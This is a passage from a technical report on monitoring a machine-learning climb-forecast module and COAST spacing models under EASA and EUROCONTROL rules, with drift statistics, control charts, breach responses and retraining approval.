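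This is a harsh standard for the monitors of conditions and inputs, which aren't designed to predict errors. A designer may want to reject an image taken at a 15-degree roll if nobody has tested the network at that angle, even if the network would get it right. Still, Dario and colleagues judge the resulting availability too low for safety-critical use.

The team then degraded the test images with brightness changes, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, at three strengths each. With the weakest noise, the network was wrong on 32 per cent of images. The unfamiliar-input monitor caught all of these errors, but only by rejecting nearly every image. At the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82 per cent, and the model-behaviour monitor caught fewer than 6 per cent of the errors. With medium frosted blur, the unfamiliar-input monitor caught only about one error in six.

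The percentages don't transfer to climb forecasts, which use ten values instead of an image. Input monitors may do even worse there on ordinary flights, because take-off mass isn't one of the ten. The evaluation method does transfer, because the Network Manager eventually learns how nearly every flight climbed. It can run a proposed monitor on archived flights and check whether the flagged flights have larger forecast errors than the rest. If they don't, the monitor is sending flights to the fallback more or less at random.

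The definition of success in such a test also matters. Kaakai and Raffi describe brightness and blur monitors for a system that inspects car welds. When an independent laboratory tested the monitors on 11,000 images, they detected 90 to 100 per cent of the clearly degraded ones but raised many false alarms. The laboratory counted degraded images, not wrong classifications, so the result doesn't show how many of the system's errors the monitors would catch.

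### A statistic for changes in traffic

Drift in the inputs can be summarised in one number. A common choice is the population stability index, which compares the share of each category in current traffic with its share in the training data:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the current share of category i and qᵢ is its share in training. The index is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose the mix of aircraft changes as follows:

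| Group | Training | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-aisle jets | 60% | 52% | 0.011 |
| Wide-body jets | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Turboprops | 15% | 13% | 0.003 |
| Business jets | 15% | 25% | 0.051 |

The index is 0.065, and analysts in consumer credit, where the measure is popular, often treat anything below 0.1 as stable. But if the average error is one minute for airliners and four for business jets, as in an earlier example, the average over all flights rises from 1.45 to 1.75 minutes, an increase of 21 per cent. The 0.1 threshold doesn't account for how hard each group is to predict. It would be more useful to set a limit on the expected error, Σ pᵢeᵢ, where eᵢ is the average error for group i.

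The index also fails for a new aircraft type, because the type's share of the training data is zero and the formula divides by that share. Analysts usually avoid this by merging small categories or adding a tiny constant. Merging would hide the new type among the others, so the Network Manager should count new types separately.

EASA mentions that the module's library stores the mean and standard deviation of the training data, which it uses to put the inputs on a common scale. These could serve as a baseline for detecting drift if used with care. The average day of the year, one of the inputs, is about 16 in January, far below the average for training data that cover whole years. Every January would therefore look like drift unless it were compared with other Januaries. The library also converts airline and aircraft type names into numbers, and the average of those numbers has no meaning.

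A change that leaves the inputs as they were, such as a new fuel policy, shows up only in the prediction errors, so statistics on the inputs cannot detect it.

### A control chart for one aircraft type

A control chart separates a real change in errors from ordinary variation. The provider plots the number of wrong predictions in each period and draws a limit three standard deviations above the normal level. For n flights with a normal error rate p, the limit is

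np + 3 × √(np(1 − p)).

In a hypothetical example, one aircraft type makes 30 of the day's 30,000 flights. The error rate, meaning the share of flights with a climb time outside the tolerance, is normally 1 per cent for every type. A one-minute shift in this type's climb times raises its error rate to 10 per cent.

A chart of all flights is almost useless for detecting this change. It normally shows 300 errors a day with a standard deviation of about 17, so its limit is 352. The change adds 30 × 0.09 = 2.7 errors a day, which is small compared with the ordinary daily variation. Even in a running total, the extra errors would take about a year to exceed three standard deviations.

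A weekly chart for the type alone is far more sensitive. In 210 flights, the expected number of errors is normally 2.1, and the limit is

2.1 + 3 × √(210 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 6.4,

so seven errors would raise an alarm. After the change, a week brings about 21.

Watching many types separately produces more false alarms. A type of this size has about a 0.6 per cent chance of seven or more errors in a normal week, so 200 such types would produce about one false alarm a week. Raising the threshold to ten errors would reduce this to about one every year and a half, and the chart would still detect the rise to 10 per cent within a week more than 99 per cent of the time. It would usually not detect a smaller rise, from 1 to 2 per cent, which requires a longer window.

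The formula assumes that errors on different flights are independent. But a day of strong winds can cause errors in many forecasts at once, so the true variation is larger and false alarms will be more frequent than calculated here. Comparing the aircraft type with similar aircraft on the same days would remove much of this effect. A lower limit on the chart of all flights, here 248 errors, is also useful, because a sudden improvement may mean that position reports are missing and the badly predicted flights are no longer being counted.

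Counting errors discards information, because a flight that is 1.9 minutes late counts the same as one that is exactly on time. A chart of the average signed error keeps it. With a standard deviation of 0.78 minutes, the limits for a day's 30 flights are

±3 × 0.78 ÷ √30 = ±0.43 minutes.

A shift of one minute is well outside this chart's limits, so the chart would almost certainly detect it on the first day. But it would miss a change that made half the flights faster and half slower, which the count of errors would catch. The two charts use the same data, and the Network Manager could easily run both.

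### A worked set of criteria

The table below applies these methods to the climb-and-descent service, using illustrative figures. Its bounds for wind, airspace changes and airline policies replace the looser ones given earlier and add up to 0.7 minutes. The bounds also determine how much data each criterion needs. With a margin of three standard errors, an average is accurate to within 0.3 minutes after about 60 flights and 0.2 minutes after about 135.

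| Measure | Bound | Window | Assumption watched | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flights outside the two-minute tolerance, for each listed group | 5% | Calendar month | All that affect accuracy, listed or not | Report that the service is outside its specification; use BADA for the group if it does better |
| Number of flights outside the tolerance, for each aircraft type | Control limit (fewer than 10 in 210 flights) | Week | Wrong predictions don't come in runs (A-02) | Look for a shared cause; use BADA for the type if it does better |
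| Change in average signed error, for each airline | 0.3 minutes | 30 days and at least 60 flights | Airlines keep their fuel and speed policies | Ask the airline what has changed |
| Change in average signed error, for each departure airport | 0.2 minutes | First 135 flights after an airspace change | Airspace changes alter few climbs | Compare the old and new departure routes |
| Extra climb-time error in strong winds | 0.2 minutes | Three months | The network can do without weather inputs | Test the discarded wind features again |
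| Share of departures from a new airport outside the tolerance | 5% | First 500 flights, with a check after every 100 | Climbs there resemble those from neighbouring airports | Use BADA for that airport if it does better |
| Share of predictions with an invalid or replaced value, for each field | 5% in an hour, 0.5% in a day | Hour and day | Flight plans give the correct airline, type and registration | Use BADA for the affected flights and repair the feed |
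| Share of flights by types with under 1,000 training flights | 1% | Month | Few flights use rare types | Use BADA for them and collect more data |
| Expected error for the current mix of traffic | 10% above baseline | Month | Traffic resembles that of the training period | Examine the groups that have grown |
| Change in the older method's climb rates on fixed test flights | 1% | Before each BADA update | The older calculation stays as it was in training | Keep the old tables for the network's input |
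| Share of requests that use the fallback | 6% | Hour | The network supplies most climb rates | Find out why Curtain is rejecting or missing predictions |
| Share of requests for which the fallback has no usable rate | 0.05% | Hour | The fallback doesn't fail for all flights (A-03) | Repair it at once, even if the network is working |
| Slowest 0.1% of answers, timed from the message that requires a new trajectory | 50 milliseconds | Five minutes | Requests stay within the tested load | Bypass the module |
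| Time until memory runs out at the current trend | At least 7 days | Day | Shortages of computing resources (A-01) are rare | Restart at a quiet hour and look for a leak |
| Share of planted errors that users report | At least 80% | Exercise twice a year | Users notice and report unrealistic trajectories | Brief users and rely less on their reports |
| Share of flights with a usable record of their climb, for each group | At least 98% | Day | The data behind the accuracy measures are complete | Treat the group's accuracy as unknown |

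The table covers only climb and descent forecasts. The Network Manager would still need its existing criteria for distributing flight plans and assigning transponder codes, since a wrong trajectory can affect both.

EUROCONTROL could test this set of measurements before relying on it by replaying archived traffic with deliberate faults. Engineers could corrupt one input field, slow the module down, or train a copy of the network without one aircraft type, then check which measurements go out of bounds in each case. The archive also contains real changes, such as the opening of Berlin Brandenburg. Replaying that airport's first 500 departures would show whether the criterion for new airports responds, and how quickly.

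A replay might also reveal a bad forecast that breaches no limit. For example, the network could predict a steady climb for an aircraft that levels off at flight level 150 and then climbs quickly enough to reach flight level 250 on time. The forecast would put the aircraft in the wrong sectors during the climb but still count as accurate, because the specification sets a tolerance only at flight level 250. A tighter bound wouldn't catch this error, so the Network Manager would have to add a tolerance at a lower flight level to the specification.

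## Keeping the case valid after breaches, retraining and changes of use

A measurement may cross its bound because the network has become less accurate, the position data is faulty, or the bound was too tight from the start. The provider usually has to limit the harm before it knows the cause. EASA describes monitoring as a way to maintain confidence in the safety support argument during operation, but its guidance on monitoring does not prescribe a response to a breach. The provider therefore has to decide in advance how to respond and who may order each response.

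### Choosing a response

An aircraft type might have 210 flights a week, with 21 falling outside the two-minute tolerance when the control chart allows fewer than ten. An engineer should first check the position reports for those flights, since faulty reports would make good forecasts look bad, and then check whether BADA would have done better on the same flights.

Suppose BADA would have missed 12 of the 210 flights. Seven of these were missed by both methods, so they don't help to choose between them. Of the 19 flights that only one method missed, the network missed 14 and BADA missed five. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this unfavourable to the network would occur about 3 per cent of the time. That is fair evidence for moving the type to BADA, and the move is easy to reverse.

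The table sets out the main responses. EUROCONTROL has published no such plan, so the allocation of decisions is a suggestion.

| Response | When it fits | Who could order it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate and change nothing yet | The service still meets its specification and BADA does no better | NM Lab |
| Restrict the domain by sending one aircraft type, airline or airport to BADA | The errors have a shared cause and BADA does better | NM Lab, with the duty team |
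| Switch every flight to BADA | Errors are growing quickly in many groups | Duty team, at any hour |
| Correct the specification | The service can't keep its promise and users can accept a weaker one | Senior management, after consulting users |
| Withdraw the module | Repairs have failed, or the module threatens the process it shares with Curtain | Senior management |

The duty team can act quickly only if the original case covers the switch to BADA. EASA wants the provider to argue that a change behaves as specified while it is being brought into service, and the same reasoning applies to taking it out of service. If engineers have tested switching all flights to BADA during a busy morning, the duty team can order the switch without further analysis.

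Correcting the specification needs the most caution. Raising the permitted share of flights outside the tolerance from 5 to 8 per cent, for example, would end a breach without improving the forecasts. It would also change what users receive, so any users that are air traffic services providers would have to assess the effect on safety.

A group that has moved to BADA also needs a way to return to the module. The module can keep predicting those flights in the background so that engineers can compare its predictions with the flown climbs. If 59 consecutive flights were within the tolerance, engineers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent fall outside it. At 30 flights a day that takes two days, though a longer trial would be wiser because one day's weather can affect many flights.

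### Why a retrained network is a new change

When a new aircraft type appears, the lasting fix will often be to retrain the network on flights that include it. EASA expects evidence to come from known versions of the components and known sets of the data used to produce or verify them. The assessment is valid only while the configuration remains the one described in the argument. A retrained network is a different version, so the old test results no longer support it.

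Retraining can change every weight in a model at once, so a reviewer cannot read the changed lines and argue that the rest is untouched, as they could with ordinary software. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a paper comparing aviation certification with AI governance, quotes an earlier study's finding that the link between a learned system's requirements and its implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic", so nobody can trace a given output back to a written requirement.

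A retrained model can therefore perform better on average and still make new errors. Suppose retraining reduces the number of flights outside the tolerance from 1,200 to 1,140 out of 30,000. The new version might have brought 400 flights within the tolerance and pushed 340 others outside it, perhaps most of them from one airline. Engineers should compare the two versions flight by flight, using flights that took place after the training data for both versions ends. They could also run the new version alongside the old one on live traffic for a few weeks without using its output.

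The version includes the weights, the table of aircraft types, the averages used to scale the inputs, the TensorFlow release and the BADA tables used for the network's tenth input. If type 17 was a small jet in the old aircraft-type table and is a wide-body in the new one, using new weights with the old table would produce plausible but wrong climb rates. Since the library can swap two loaded models by exchanging their names, a name alone doesn't identify which model made a prediction. The module should log an identifier calculated from the weights and tables.

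### Approving small updates in advance

A provider that retrained after each 28-day cycle of airspace changes would make 13 updates a year. If a full assessment took six weeks, every new network would be out of date before it entered service.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, describes a mismatch between the iterative way engineers develop machine learning and aviation standards that prescribe a sequence of documented stages. It points to proposals for a more agile process that remains compatible with certification. *HUCAN*, a paper by Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues from an EU-funded project on certifying advanced automation, argues that certification must become a continuous process instead of a single event. However, their toolbox contains no methods for learning assurance, so they do not provide a test for a retrained network to pass.

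EASA is more cautious. The agency explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, that its proposed AI rules don't permit learning during operation in certified environments. It expects developers to train models offline and introduce updates through "controlled and documented change processes". The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants AI systems to meet the same certification standards as any other civil aviation system.

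Neither view rules out approving changes in advance, and the EU's rules on ground equipment already provide for a version of this. Garcia-Chico (2025) explains in EASA's *Information Session on NPA2025-06* that the organisation designing the equipment lists the minor changes it anticipates, and the certificate covers them. The organisation can then approve those changes itself, but a major change needs a new certificate. The slides don't classify retraining as minor or major. EASA tentatively plans a second package of guidance between 2026 and 2028, with more detail on the distinction.

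The disagreement is about whether approving a procedure can replace examining each result. When engineers add recent flights to the training data but keep the same inputs, network design and tests, a fixed procedure probably covers most of what a reviewer would check. But a new input or a new kind of user raises questions that the old tests don't address.

Small changes can also add up. If each update is allowed to raise the share of an airline's flights outside the tolerance by 0.3 percentage points, that share could grow from 1 to 4.9 per cent over 13 updates, even though every update passed. Engineers would have to compare each update with the first approved version as well as the previous one. With that safeguard, advance approval seems reasonable for flow forecasts, but it is harder to defend where a wrong prediction can put two aircraft too close together.

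### The same error on final approach

A new use can invalidate the case even if the software stays the same. A flow manager counting aircraft per hour may tolerate a two-minute error in a predicted climb, but a controller who has to keep aircraft 5 miles apart could not rely on a forecast that might be wrong by 12 miles.

EUROCONTROL's COAST models, for spacing aircraft on final approach, are used in this more demanding way. The older rules set a minimum distance between one aircraft and the next, say 4 nautical miles. At a ground speed of 140 knots, the second aircraft covers that distance in 103 seconds. A headwind that cuts the ground speed to 110 knots lengthens the gap to 131 seconds and reduces the landing rate by about a fifth. Time-based separation keeps the gap at 103 seconds, which at 110 knots is 3.1 nautical miles.

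COAST's flying-time and buffer models convert that time into a distance, and the controller's screen shows two markers behind the leading aircraft. The final marker shows how close the follower may be when the leader reaches the runway threshold. The initial marker allows extra room because the gap shrinks when the leader slows down first. If the leader slows from 160 to 130 knots one minute before the follower does, the gap shrinks by half a mile.

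EASA lists three hazards:

- **Wake encounter.** The follower flies into the leader's turbulent wake before it has weakened enough.
- **Runway collision.** The follower arrives before the leader has left the runway.
- **Mid-air collision.** The aircraft come closer than the minimum distance for radar separation.

Each hazard must be no more likely per approach than under the older distance rules. This is a claim about risk, and the Network Manager's safety support case never has to include one.

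The two-minute tolerance for climb forecasts would be far too loose here, because it is longer than the 103-second gap. Even a much smaller error matters. If the model predicts 110 knots and the aircraft flies at 125, the aircraft covers the 3.1 miles in about 91 seconds, 12 seconds less than intended. In flow planning, a 12-second error would put an aircraft in the wrong hourly count only if it was due within 12 seconds of the boundary, or about one time in 300.

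Besides the 1 per cent limit on the closest pairs, COAST requires that no more than 50 per cent of pairs be closer in time than the median under the distance rules in light wind, and no more than 10 per cent closer than the 10th percentile. With only the 1 per cent limit, the tool could move nearly every pair to just above the 1st percentile and still pass.

The displayed distance has safeguards that don't depend on learning:

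distance = max(radar minimum, runway distance, min(older wake distance, time-based wake distance)).

The time-based wake distance is the largest of the three distances calculated for the 50, 10 and 1 per cent limits, and the runway distance gives the leader time to clear the runway. The tool derives both from the predicted flying time, so one bad prediction can make both too short. The radar minimum still limits the error, but it protects least where the wake is strongest. If the minimum is 3 miles, a pair that needs 3.1 miles can be at most 0.1 miles too close. Behind a heavy aircraft, where the older rule might require 6 miles and the correct time-based distance is 4.7, the pair can be up to 1.7 miles too close.

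The response to a breach also has to be faster. At an airport with 600 landings a day, 4,200 approaches would be exposed to an error that took a week to find. The obvious fallback is to return to the distance rules, but this would move the markers while controllers were already guiding aircraft towards them. One of EASA's safety criteria for COAST therefore covers choosing the operating mode and switching between modes.

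### Who has to check the assumptions

The Network Manager holds its own predictions, flight records and software, so it can monitor the climb module from end to end. For COAST, three organisations share the work. EUROCONTROL trains and validates the models and has written a generic safety assessment. An approved design or production organisation builds them into the controller's equipment, and EASA expects it to provide the data recording. The local air traffic control provider carries out the full safety assessment and obtains approval to use the system.

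The local provider and the equipment organisation also confirm the software assurance level, which needs the local authority's agreement. EUROCONTROL expects it to be level 3, one step stricter than for the climb module.

EUROCONTROL can't make the following assumptions true from a distance, so it has to hand them over with the models. The checks are suggestions.

| Assumption | What the local provider could check |
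|---|---|
| The arrival list gives the correct order and types of aircraft | Differences between the list and the actual landings |
| Wind measurements are current and accurate | Missing readings, and differences between sensors |
| Traffic and approach procedures resemble those in the local test data | Spacing errors by aircraft type, airline and runway |
| Controllers keep aircraft at or behind the final marker | Share of pairs closer than the marker allows |
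| The equipment runs the version that the developers tested | The version identifier recorded with each prediction |

A contract should also require the local provider to send the recorded data to EUROCONTROL. Otherwise EUROCONTROL could retrain the models without learning where the previous version had failed, and the same errors might recur at other airports.

### The regulations on ground equipment

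Regulation (EU) 2023/1768 provides three ways to show that equipment conforms, and Regulation (EU) 2023/1769 covers the organisations that design and produce it. According to Garcia-Chico, tools for keeping aircraft separated, including those for time-based separation, need a certificate from EASA. Radars and landing aids need a declaration by the design organisation, and local flow management tools need only a statement of compliance, the least stringent of the three.

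The method depends on what the equipment does, so a climb model built into a separation tool could need a certificate even if a flow tool using the same model didn't. When one piece of equipment performs several functions, the strictest applicable method covers all of it. According to Garcia-Chico's slides, the regulations cover flow management but not the Network Manager's other network functions. The slides don't mention ETFMS, so they don't show how the rules treat a module that all ETFMS services share.

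Each design also needs its own part number, and the numbering must reflect later changes. This would help keep evidence with the right version, as long as each new set of weights gets a new number. The guidance Garcia-Chico presented was a proposal, open for comment until 23 January 2026.

### EASA's proposed rules on AI

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in Chapter III, Section 2, and Article 108 brings them into aviation law. EASA responded with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. EASA told Halldale that the proposal would require organisations to "define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations, and maintain traceable records". Monitoring would continue throughout operation, and the records would support investigations and oversight. EASA's description includes no common error limit, so providers would still have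 to choose their own bounds.

The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them. It excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary by the drone-regulation site 120magl. EASA places COAST at the lowest level the proposal covers, assistance to people. The exclusion could still matter because COAST's hazards include collisions, although controllers can intervene before a wrong marker leads to one.

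A second proposal, planned for 2026, would connect these general requirements to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists Regulation 2017/373 and both equipment regulations among those EASA intends to amend. The project could therefore change the rules for safety support cases and for equipment. EASA (2026) did not include the second proposal in the recent work it described to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September.

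EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The non-binding paper extends the earlier guidance to advanced automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the paper's opening chapters, reports that the initial safety, security and ethics assessments feed into a continuous risk assessment after entry into service. Developers could also gather experience through "shadow operations", which would suit testing a retrained network alongside the old one.

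Neither NPA 2025-07 nor EASA's concept paper was final in September 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments on the NPA had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA was still calling the concept paper a proposed issue. The Network Manager doesn't have to wait for either document, because Regulation 2017/373 already requires monitoring criteria for its changes.

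Related standards and laws are also unfinished. EUROCAE was aiming to complete ED-324, its standard for AI in aviation, in December 2026, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to the AI Act and the EU's basic aviation regulation. The Council and Parliament later provisionally agreed to delay some of the AI Act's rules, according to CoinGeek's *EU lawmakers agree provisional deal on simplified AI rules*.
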